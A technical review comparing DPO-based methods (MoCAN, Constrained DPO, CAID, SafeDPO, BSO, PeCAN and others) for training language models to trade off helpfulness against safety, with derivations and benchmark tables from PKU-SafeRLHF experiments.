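Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and −6 for safety, while answer B scores 1 and 2. At λ = 0, A leads by 3 points and is labelled the preferred answer 95% of the time. Each unit of λ reduces that lead by 8 points, so the two answers are level at λ = 0.375. At λ = 1, B leads by 5 points and is preferred more than 99% of the time. If A had been both more helpful and safer, no λ would have put B ahead. Raising λ therefore moves conflicting pairs from the helpfulness order to the safety order, starting with those where the safety difference is largest relative to the helpfulness difference.

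MoCAN and the single-objective baselines thus use the same loss but different labels. The labels differ partly because of λ and partly because Huang and colleagues' baselines learn from human rankings, whereas MoCAN learns from Beaver scores. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the training pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the reward model agreed with the human helpfulness ranking 83.12% of the time and the cost model agreed with the human safety ranking 77.80% of the time. Even at λ = 0, MoCAN would train on noticeably different labels from the helpfulness-only baseline. Training on Beaver scores gives MoCAN an advantage whenever the same Beaver models do the evaluation.

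Liu and colleagues removed that advantage in their experiment by relabelling the baseline's pairs with the reward model too. Their method, Constrained DPO, searches for λ by repeated training. It starts at λ = 0.5, relabels 15,000 BeaverTails pairs and runs DPO. It then samples the new model's answers to 1,000 prompts, four for each, and measures their average cost. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. After up to 15 rounds, it returns the most helpful model that met the limit.

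Constrained DPO also simplifies the relabelling by always preferring the answer with the higher combined score. An answer that is ahead by 0.1 gets the same label as one that is ahead by 10, so the labels carry no information about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof that relabelled DPO finds the constrained optimum assumes random labels. Fixed labels also change what happens when λ is large. In the ideal formula, helpfulness keeps some weight at every finite λ, but with fixed labels, a large enough λ reproduces the cost model's safety order on every pair without a tie. The training data are then identical to those of a safety-only model with the same scorer.

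CAID, from Zhang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It takes MoCAN's λ as a starting point, then corrects it over four rounds. In each round it samples 64 answers to each of 600 prompts from the current model and measures the safety gain over the reference. It then sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(\text{safety gain}-b)\big)$$

where η is a small step size, relabels the pairs and runs one epoch of DPO. Zhang and colleagues call this "multi-shot" training and compare it with "one-shot" training, which runs four epochs with MoCAN's λ held fixed. The DPO training takes equally long either way, but sampling and scoring add nearly three hours, for a total of about 5.5 hours per model.

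The primal-dual method of Du and colleagues needs no relabelling. After training a helpfulness-only model $\pi_H$, it trains a second model on the safety pairs. Du and colleagues write the loss for this second stage with the reference model in every term, but those terms cancel. If $y_s$ is the safer answer and $y_u$ the less safe one, what remains is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

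This is the standard DPO loss on safety pairs, with the helpfulness-only model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. It also follows from Wachi and colleagues' result on retraining a helpfulness-only model for safety. The two methods therefore have the same objective when β and λ are the same, although Du and colleagues treat them as competitors. Any difference in scores must then come from the starting point or other training settings.

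With λ fixed, this loss contains no threshold. Du and colleagues tested fixed values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, along with an adaptive version that continues from the λ = 2 model, measures average cost with a Beaver cost model and adjusts λ. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, several human annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, and the estimated cost is the logarithm of the odds of "unsafe". Three "unsafe" labels out of four give a cost of log 3, or about 1.1, and an even split gives zero, a reference point that preference pairs don't provide.

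### How close the models come to the threshold

Huang and colleagues tested whether training with the λ that MoCAN computes produces the predicted safety gain. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each to compute λ for eight margins, trained a model at each λ with β = 0.1, and scored two answers per prompt on the test set.

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
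| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, although the last is right at its edge. For the other two, at λ = 0.50 and 0.90, the model was slightly safer than predicted. No model fell short of its prediction by more than about 0.2 points, measured from the middle of the interval. Predicted safety also rises more slowly at higher λ, gaining 4.9 points from 0.10 to 0.90 but only 1.9 from 0.90 to 2.00.

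In the first row, λ = 0.10 still gives safety a little weight, yet the model is less safe than the reference. Average safety in the ideal solution never falls as λ rises, so the helpfulness-only model (λ = 0) should be even less safe. It would then fail the safety constraint even with a margin of zero, so the constraint would rule it out in this experiment.

One-shot training did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on margins from 3 to 9. All figures below are gains over the reference model on the test set.

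| Margin $b$ | One-shot helpfulness | One-shot safety | Multi-shot helpfulness | Multi-shot safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.33 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 7.48 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 8.43 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 6.15 |
| 7 | 6.93 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 7.14 |
| 8 | 4.39 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 8.73 |
| 9 | 4.27 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 11.42 |

One-shot training reached the target margin only at $b = 8$ and $b = 9$. Multi-shot training reached every margin except 4, where it fell short by about 0.5 points. The results for margins 3 and 4 are identical, so they probably come from the same model. On average, one-shot models landed 1.5 points above or below their target, and multi-shot models 0.7. The largest multi-shot miss was an overshoot of 2.4 points at $b = 9$, where a weaker emphasis on safety might have left the model more helpful.

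The reference model's average safety score on the test set was −6.96, so a gain of about 7 brings the average to zero, the boundary between unsafe and safe answers on the Beaver scale. Models that meet a margin of 3 or 5 still give answers that are unsafe on average.

It is unclear why one-shot training met its targets in one paper and missed them in the other. Both teams used the same reference model, dataset, scorers and β. But Zhang and colleagues' one-shot λ for a margin of 9 was 0.823, while Huang and colleagues found that λ = 0.75 corresponded to a gain of only 2.8. The plotted safety scores also range from roughly −50 to 30 in the later paper and −20 to 20 in the earlier one. The teams may have prepared the text for the scorer differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a 5-point gain in one paper should not be treated as equal to a 5-point gain in the other.

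Zhang and colleagues attribute the one-shot misses to the gap between the ideal optimum and what a neural network can represent. Repeatedly correcting λ is meant to close this gap, but their training record for $b = 9$ suggests another cause. The step size was only 0.0005, and the plotted λ stays between 0.81 and 0.835, within about 2% of its starting value. Since λ was between 0.51 and 0.56 for a margin of 6, such a small change should change safety by a few tenths of a point at most. Yet the multi-shot model scored 2.6 points higher than the one-shot model on helpfulness and 1.8 points higher on safety.

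Most of that lead must have come from something other than the new λ. Multi-shot training also draws fresh labels in each round and uses a validation set to choose which round's model to keep, and either could help. The choice of round certainly matters. At $b = 9$, the gains were 11.40 for helpfulness and 5.38 for safety after the first round, and 6.55 and 11.30 after the second. A fair test of the correction step would run the same four rounds with λ frozen. For a margin of 6, the step size was 20 times as large and λ moved further, so correction may have contributed more there.

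Constrained DPO narrowly met its average cost limit of zero. λ settled at around 0.4, and the resulting model had an average cost of −0.58. At λ = 1, the average cost was −9.47, far below the limit.

Du and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that the possible violation of the limit shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, preference pairs and safety labels grows, provided the pairs cover the relevant answers well. But the guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, and a developer would normally release the last or best one.

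### Where the single-objective models fall

Liu and colleagues give the clearest figures for a single-objective model. They scored five answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. Their reference model was LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails. The cost limit corresponds to a safety score of zero or more.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.78 | −10.63 |
| Helpfulness-only DPO | 6.16 | −12.45 |
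| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | 0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | 9.47 |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 0.39 | 11.64 |

Helpfulness-only training raised helpfulness by 4.4 points and lowered safety by 1.8. That drop is small compared with the 12 points by which the model falls short of the safety limit. The reference model was already unsafe on average, and ignoring safety mainly left it that way. The model that met the limit, at λ = 0.4, scored 1.9 points lower on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model.

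The experiment had no safety-only model, so the coin-flip line cannot join the two single-objective models, but it can join the helpfulness-only model to the λ = 1 model. A developer who used the helpfulness-only model for 41% of answers and the λ = 1 model for the rest would average 0.58 on safety and 4.22 on helpfulness. The λ = 0.4 model scores 4.26 on helpfulness at the same level of safety. In this experiment, training a model to fall just inside the safety limit therefore brought almost no benefit over mixing two models on either side of it. The λ = 1 model was also trained on relabelled data, so this result counts against fine adjustment of λ but not against the method as a whole.

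Zhang and colleagues' results do worse on this test. Suppose a developer uses the multi-shot model for $b = 5$ in 48% of cases and the one for $b = 9$ otherwise. The average safety gain is then 8.73, the same as the $b = 8$ model's, but the helpfulness gain is 8.25 instead of 7.04. Mixing the same two models also beats the $b = 6$ and $b = 7$ models, by 0.7 and 0.4 points of helpfulness. The $b = 5$ model scores higher than the $b = 3$ model on both measures, despite its stricter constraint. Such irregularities suggest that differences between training runs are large compared with the effect of moving the margin by one point. The published confidence intervals do not include these differences, because they measure only variation among answers from a single trained model.

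Zhang and colleagues show the two single-objective models only as points in a plot, so their scores can only be read approximately. The plot's safety axis extends down to −5 even though every constrained model gained safety, probably because the helpfulness-only model lost several points relative to the reference. Zhang and colleagues say that safer answers tend to be less helpful overall, as expected. They claim a better trade-off curve for multi-shot than for one-shot training, but they do not say how far either curve lies above the line between the two DPO models. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers directly, the multi-shot models also won on both helpfulness and safety at most margins.

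Besides Beaver scores, Huang and colleagues report win rates against the reference model, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. They claim that, on these win rates, MoCAN had the best safety at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of the helpfulness-only model, the safety-only model and the first Safe RLHF model. The judge was not used to produce the training labels, so MoCAN's use of Beaver scores cannot by itself explain the result. The comparison is weaker at the safe end, because the plotted safety-only model used a β one-tenth of MoCAN's.

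In the primal-dual experiments, the single-objective baseline is a safety-only model. Du and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated on its test prompts and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They report that their models with λ of 2, 3 or 4 outperformed the safety-only model on the test prompts, and that their method beat all the others on TruthfulQA. Their main plot omits the helpfulness-only model, although their method trains one in its first stage. Including it would have shown how much helpfulness is lost in the second stage.

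Safe RLHF's ranking depends on which of its models a paper uses. The MoCAN and Constrained DPO papers both compare their methods with Beaver-v1, from the first training round. In Liu and colleagues' table, it is the safest model but also the least helpful, scoring below the reference model on helpfulness. This may be partly because Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca, while the other models were trained from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2. Du and colleagues used Beaver-v3, from the third round, which did worse than their method on TruthfulQA but better on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. They note that Safe RLHF trains separate reward and cost models and would not fit on the single 96 GB GPU that was enough for most of their experiments. Huang and colleagues report that MoCAN trains in about 15 hours on one GPU and estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF. The DPO-based methods need less compute, but the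 evidence that they match the third-round model on quality is mixed.

### What a threshold on the average allows

All four methods constrain only the average cost, which can leave many harmful answers. The λ = 0.4 model from Constrained DPO has a mean cost of −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70. If the costs are roughly symmetric around the mean, nearly half the answers have a cost above zero, which counts as unsafe. Liu and colleagues confirm that this model gave more harmful answers than the λ = 1 model. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model explained how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs officials. The λ = 1 model mostly redirected the question to licences, shipping and customs clearance. Beaver-v1, which has the best average cost of the three, recommended finding a reliable smuggler.

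Sample answers from Zhang and colleagues show the same unevenness at $b = 7$, where the average should be close to the border of safety. When asked how to launder money without detection, the one-shot model listed nine methods. The multi-shot model refused, but added the odd claim that money launderers use legal and established processes. The safety-only model briefly described shell companies, false names and trusts. It also described ways to cyberbully someone, after a sentence about the harm this causes. Both of its answers are less detailed than the helpfulness-only model's, but neither is a refusal. This might be expected, since even the safer answer in a training pair is often unsafe.

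Helpfulness-only training does not make every answer worse. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to punch a colleague and asks whether to aim for the face or the stomach. The reference model suggested the face for a light punch and the stomach for a harder one. The helpfulness-only model advised against violence and proposed ways to raise the problem with the colleague. But it gave detailed techniques when asked how to write a phishing email. These few examples do not show how common either pattern is.

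Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger check on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of prompts that test whether models comply with dangerous instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated the multi-shot models as safer than the one-shot models at every margin from 3 to 9, including $b = 8$, where the one-shot model had the higher average safety score on the ordinary test set. A model can therefore have a better average Beaver score than another but be less safe on the requests where a developer most wants a refusal.

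## Benchmark comparisons with methods that relabel or re-weight the preference pairs

MoCAN and Constrained DPO relabel preference pairs using two scoring models and a multiplier λ. A simpler approach keeps the DPO loss and the helpfulness ranking, but overrides the ranking on some pairs using the safe/unsafe label that annotators have already given each answer.

### The safe-first rule

The baseline DPO-safe-first comes from *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, a paper on combining separately trained models. It marks the more helpful answer as preferred if both answers are safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the three hypothetical pairs below, X is always the more helpful answer and Y the safer one.

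| Prompt | Answer X | Answer Y | Helpfulness-only | Safety-only | Safe-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I remove a wasp nest? | Safe: full instructions with precautions | Safe: "Call a professional" | X | Y | X |
| How do I secretly read my partner's messages? | Unsafe: explains how to install spyware | Safe: declines and suggests talking | X | Y | Y |
| How do I break into a government database? | Unsafe: detailed method | Unsafe: vague method | X | Y | Y |

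The safe-first rule differs from safety-only training only when both answers are safe. Such pairs may be rare in PKU-SafeRLHF. The GPT-4o-mini judgements in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* imply that they make up less than 2% of the data, although human labellers are probably more lenient.

The rule brought modest gains. On Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), it raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 0.89 and the safety score from −2.27 to −0.17. The safety scores for Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) were −0.45 and −0.47, so all three models were still slightly unsafe on average.

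The same experiments include BFPO (bi-factorial preference optimisation), which re-weights pairs. BFPO sets a target for how far training should separate the more helpful answer from the other. The target is proportional to

$$\tfrac{3}{2} I_w - \tfrac{1}{2} I_l - \alpha$$

where $I_w$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if not, $I_l$ is the same for the other answer, and α is a constant. With α = 0.5, the target is 1 when only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 when both are safe, −0.5 when neither is, and −1 when only the less helpful answer is safe. A negative target reverses the preference.

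Safe-first training beat BFPO on safety by 1.0 to 1.4 points on the three models and lost at most 0.12 points of helpfulness. But the experiments used a version of BFPO rewritten to fit the DPO loss. The original, which uses a squared loss, might do better.

### SafeDPO: a helpfulness-only model without its unsafe answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to Safe RLHF's first formulation, which requires every answer to be safe and not just the average. They replace the reward with

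$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

and insert it into the earlier formula for the best solution. Unsafe answers then get a probability of zero, and safe answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the ideal helpfulness-only model. With a perfect safety classifier, a developer could obtain the same distribution by sampling from that model until a safe answer came up. The result requires the reference model to have at least some minimum probability of giving a safe answer to every prompt. This is a mild condition, since a refusal counts as safe.

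In the earlier example with four answers, B and C are safe and A and D are not. Under the formula, the model gives B 95% of the time and C 5%, for an average helpfulness of 0.86. The model constrained only to keep average safety at zero reached 1.13, but 36% of its answers were unsafe. Excluding every unsafe answer also moves the model further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 1.20.

To train towards this target, SafeDPO changes the helpfulness pairs as follows:

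- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is left out.

SafeDPO would therefore treat the wasp and spyware pairs as the safe-first rule does, but drop the database pair, because both of its answers have a reward of minus infinity and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The method needs helpfulness rankings and safe/unsafe labels, but no safety rankings.

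Kim and colleagues then add a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer ("mixed" pairs). The loss for such a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - s_\theta(x,y_{\text{unsafe}}) - \Delta\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward from the DPO derivation. The margin works as a re-weighting. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.05 once the preferred answer leads by 3 points of implicit reward. With Δ = 10, the weight is above 0.99 at both stages. It falls to 0.5 only when the lead reaches 10, which at β = 0.1 means that the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. In practice, mixed pairs keep nearly full weight throughout training.

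Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged, because unsafe answers already have zero probability there. But no finite amount of training reaches that optimum, so the margin can make a large difference to the trained model. When the margin was too large (Δ = 50), helpfulness deteriorated. They attribute this to updates that lower the probability of unsafe answers regardless of how unlikely those answers already are.

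### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the dataset to make a reference model, then trained each DPO variant from it for three epochs at β = 0.1. One of their baselines, DPO-SafeBetter, uses the helpfulness ranking but removes every pair whose preferred answer is unsafe. SafeDPO used a margin of 10. The unified Beaver models scored one answer per test prompt, and GPT-4 judged safety separately. On the helpfulness scale, the reference model scores 0 and the helpfulness-only model scores 10, so one point equals 0.575 points of raw Beaver reward.

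| Model | Helpfulness | Safety score | Safe answers (Beaver) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | −0.77 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Helpfulness-only | 10.00 | −2.23 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| Safety-only | 0.52 | 3.14 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 9.08 | −0.20 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 3.63 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 5.97 | 96.9% | 100.0% |

SafeDPO is both more helpful and safer than the safety-only model, so a developer who wanted a safe model would have no reason to choose the safety-only one. It is also safer than any coin-flip mix of the two single-objective models. Compared with the helpfulness-only model, SafeDPO loses a little over half of that model's helpfulness gain but more than doubles the share of safe answers.

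On 172 of 798 test prompts, the Beaver cost model classified SafeDPO's answer as safe and the safety-only model's as unsafe. The reverse was true on only 3. With reference models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, SafeDPO gave safe answers 95.5% to 97.9% of the time. SafeDPO took 23 minutes to train, while Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours, including the training of its reward and cost models.

DPO-SafeBetter gives more safe answers than choosing at random between the single-objective models, which would give about 41% at the same helpfulness. But mixing the helpfulness-only model with SafeDPO would give about 48%, so filtering alone adds very little once SafeDPO is available. MoCAN did worse in the same evaluation. At λ = 2, it scored 5.97 for helpfulness with 49.8% safe answers, while choosing at random between the single-objective models would give about 54% at that helpfulness. But Kim and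 colleagues trained MoCAN from Alpaca without the extra fine-tuning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

GPT-4 ranks the two models' helpfulness in the opposite order from Beaver, scoring the safety-only model 6.69 out of 10 and the helpfulness-only model 4.32. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives harmful answers lower helpfulness scores because they are harmful. To reduce this effect, they had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both models' answers were safe. It preferred SafeDPO to the safety-only model 82% of the time and to the helpfulness-only model 62% of the time. In theory, SafeDPO's answers follow the same distribution as the helpfulness-only model's safe answers, so the second comparison should have been even. Either training did not reach the theoretical target, or GPT-5.1 still favours more cautious answers when both are safe.

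### How much comes from relabelling

In the main comparison, SafeDPO uses a margin of 10 and the other DPO models use none. Kim and colleagues also trained the baselines with the margin, so its effect can be separated from that of SafeDPO's other changes. The scores without a margin differ slightly from those in the previous table, probably because they come from new samples.

| Training pairs | Helpfulness, no margin | Safe answers, no margin | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 | Safe answers, Δ = 10 |
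|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ranking | 10.00 | 38.6% | 9.18 | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness ranking, unsafe winners removed | 9.04 | 50.5% | 8.82 | 62.1% |
| Safety ranking | 1.04 | 76.8% | 3.43 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO's relabelled pairs | plotted only | plotted only | 4.86 | 97.2% |

Removing pairs with an unsafe winner increases the share of safe answers by 12 percentage points and lowers helpfulness by 1 point. SafeDPO trains on the remaining pairs plus swapped pairs, which train the model to prefer a safe answer where annotators found the unsafe one more helpful. At Δ = 10, adding the swapped pairs raises the share of safe answers by another 35 percentage points and lowers helpfulness by 4 points. Removing the pairs that reward unsafe answers is therefore not enough, because most of the safety improvement comes from the swapped pairs.

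Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF in both helpfulness and the share of safe answers. If that share is about 89%, relabelling alone accounts for roughly 50 of the 59 percentage points that SafeDPO gains over helpfulness-only DPO, and the margin accounts for the rest.

The margin matters more when it is added to safety-only DPO, where it closes more than four-fifths of the gap with SafeDPO in safe answers and almost two-thirds of the gap in helpfulness. Kim and colleagues conclude that a margin alone cannot match SafeDPO. This is clearly true when the model is trained on the helpfulness ranking, but safety-only DPO with the margin comes close and would have been a fairer baseline for the main comparison.

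That model also helps to show what safety-only training loses. If annotators nearly always ranked a safe answer as safer than an unsafe one, safety-only training and SafeDPO treat mixed pairs identically and differ only on pairs where both answers have the same label. Safety-only training uses the safety ranking for all of these pairs, while SafeDPO uses the helpfulness ranking for safe pairs and drops unsafe ones. With equal margins, this difference accounts for gaps of 1.4 points in helpfulness and 3.4 percentage points in the share of safe answers. The helpfulness gap is probably not due to chance, since SafeDPO's mean over three training seeds had a standard error of 0.11.

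A safety margin makes the safety-only model more helpful, possibly because annotators sometimes rated a warning with practical alternatives as more helpful than compliance, as in the bribery example. Training on mixed pairs would then teach the model some helpfulness along with safety, whereas ranking two harmless answers by safety may favour the one that offers less help.

In the earlier version of *SafeDPO*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) kept pairs with two unsafe answers and ranked them by helpfulness. The 2026 version drops these pairs, yet both versions report the same SafeDPO scores in the margin experiments, 4.86 for helpfulness and 97.24% safe answers. Different training sets are unlikely to give identical results, so the scores probably come from only one of the two procedures. If they come from the earlier one, part of the difference from the baselines comes from the pairs with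 two unsafe answers.

### MODPO, BSO and the justification for the margin

The idea of adding a safety term to the DPO loss is older than SafeDPO. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on one ranking and accounts for other objectives through a margin. For a combined reward $r + \lambda g$, its loss on a helpfulness pair is equivalent to

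$$-\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The implicit reward has to represent both helpfulness and safety, so the loss subtracts the safety part before comparing the rest with the helpfulness label. With λ = 0, the loss is helpfulness-only DPO. MODPO needs a numerical safety score for each answer. If that score is 0 for safe answers and −1 for unsafe ones, MODPO's margin is the same as SafeDPO's, with λ in place of Δ.

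*BSO* (Bregman Safety Optimization), from May 2026, criticises SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the optimisation problem. It starts from a reward of $r - C$ for unsafe answers and $r$ for safe ones, where $C$ is a fixed penalty. For the best model under this reward, the odds of giving $y_w$ rather than $y_l$ are the product of three factors:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\cdot\left(\frac{p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\cdot e^{-C(h_w-h_l)/\beta}$$

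Here $p$ is the probability that annotators find one answer more helpful than the other, and $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose annotators prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one at odds of 3 to 1, with β = 1 and $C$ = 5. The helpfulness factor triples the odds of the unsafe answer, but the safety factor divides them by 148, so the final odds are about 1/49 of those in the reference model.

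Training then means matching two ratios for each pair. One comes from the helpfulness labels and the other from the current model and the penalty, and the loss measures the distance between them. Any strictly convex, sufficiently smooth function can define that distance (a Bregman divergence), and with unlimited data and model capacity all choices lead to the same optimal model. The logistic choice gives the DPO loss with a margin of $C$. *BSO* therefore presents SafeDPO as a special case whose margin can be derived.

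The derivation applies to the original helpfulness pairs, before any swapping. With the logistic choice and $C$ = 10, it gives the same loss that Kim and colleagues used for the helpfulness-only model with a margin. Only 51.6% of that model's answers were safe, probably because each pair has a single label. If the dataset recorded three annotators' judgements for an unsafe answer and a fourth's for the safe one, the margin would give the fourth judgement nearly full weight and the other three almost none, so training would push the unsafe answer down. If the dataset records only one of the three judgements for the unsafe answer, the pair has almost no effect.

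BSO, like SafeDPO, avoids this problem by swapping the labels of mixed pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe and dropping pairs with two unsafe answers. The justification is that a very large penalty would reverse the preference anyway, but using one directly would make training unstable. After the swap, the labels no longer follow the helpfulness probabilities in the derivation, and $C$ becomes a setting to tune, much like Δ. The criticism that SafeDPO's margin is heuristic therefore also applies to BSO to some extent.

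What distinguishes BSO in practice is how it weights pairs. Under the logistic loss, a pair's weight can never exceed 1. BSO's preferred alternative gives the weight

$$W(R) = \frac{R^{\,a+1}+R^{-a}}{4}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly mixed pairs count and $R$ is $e^{C}$ for a mixed pair at the start of training, compared with 1 for a pair with matching labels. The best settings were $C$ = 30 and $a$ = 0.2. Taken literally, they give a mixed pair an initial weight of about $10^{15}$, against 0.5 for a pair with matching labels. Gradient clipping limits the size of each step, but it doesn't restore the balance within a batch. Unless the code also caps the weights, pairs with matching labels would have almost no influence early in training, although *BSO* credits them with stabilising helpfulness.

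*BSO* compares its method with a fine-tuned model, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and the sequential method of Wachi and colleagues, but not with DPO trained on safety alone or helpfulness alone. It gives the scores only in plots. It reports that BSO had the highest helpfulness and the largest share of safe answers on both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with a bigger lead on the smaller Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4, used as a judge for the Llama models, also rated BSO highest on both measures.

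BSO was sensitive to its settings on Qwen. Safety got worse once $C$ reached 40, and both scores fell sharply when $a$ was 0.6 or higher. The tuning experiments used the same evaluation as the main comparison, so some of BSO's lead over SafeDPO may come from choosing the settings that happened to score best.

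## Experiments that combine the two single-objective models

SafeDPO and similar methods change the training pairs and then run DPO once. Other methods keep both rankings unchanged, train the helpfulness-only model $\pi_H$ and the safety-only model $\pi_S$, and combine the two models. The single-objective models serve as components as well as baselines.

In theory, nothing more is needed. Each ideal DPO model encodes its own score in the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's. Substituting those ratios into the formula for the constrained optimum gives

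$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_H(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Choosing between the two models by coin flip averages their probabilities, whereas this formula multiplies them. In the earlier example with four answers, multiplying favours the compromise answer B, because A and C are each very unlikely under one of the two models.

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this idea during generation, choosing each token from a weighted combination of the models' predictions. They combined three models aimed at safety, coding and general user preference. The best combination reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark to nearly zero and improved three other metrics by 7.9% to 33.3%. But the developer has to run every model for every token, and multiplying token probabilities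 only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole answers. The methods below produce a single model instead.

### PeCAN: scores from log-probabilities

PeCAN is the version of MoCAN that needs no scoring models. Huang and colleagues train both single-objective models at β = 0.1, then score each answer in the dataset with

$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_H(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

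They relabel the pairs at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in $s$, as MoCAN does with Beaver scores. They then train a third model on the new labels with DPO.

The same log-probabilities determine λ. The dual function depends on each answer's safety relative to the reference model's average. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_S/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_S)$, which is easy to estimate from the samples.

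Huang and colleagues trained PeCAN models with λ between 0.15 and 3.2 and used GPT-4-turbo to compare the models' answers with the reference model's. A higher λ again made the models safer but less helpful, and PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN overall. The plot again includes the safety-only model with the lower β rather than the one PeCAN uses, so it does not show how much PeCAN improves on its components. Huang and colleagues also did not check whether PeCAN meets its safety margin.

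They blame the gap on poorly calibrated log-probabilities. A scorer is calibrated if, for example, annotators prefer an answer about 80% of the time when the scorer gives it an 80% chance of being preferred. On the test set, the Beaver models were better calibrated overall than the two DPO models.

Calibration matters here because PeCAN adds two scores, so their sizes matter as well as their order. If the safety-only model exaggerated every difference in safety by a factor of two, PeCAN would stop at half the required margin. A larger margin could correct a uniform error like this, but not errors that vary from pair to pair. Calibration may also be worse on the pairs PeCAN relabels than on the test set, because its two component models were trained on those pairs. That training has already pushed apart the scores of the two responses in each pair, whether or not the annotators' judgements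 were sound.

### How well DPO models work as reward models

Other studies have measured whether a DPO model's implicit reward ranks answers correctly, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its implicit reward ranked 55.0% of safety pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of similar size, ranked 73.2% correctly. The two models were trained differently, so the form of the reward is only one possible reason for the gap.

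In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased or translated test answers, but about as accurate or better when the test moved to mathematics or code. The researchers suggest that the lower accuracy arises because an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Raising the reward of one answer may therefore not raise the reward of another that makes the same point in different words, and can even lower it.

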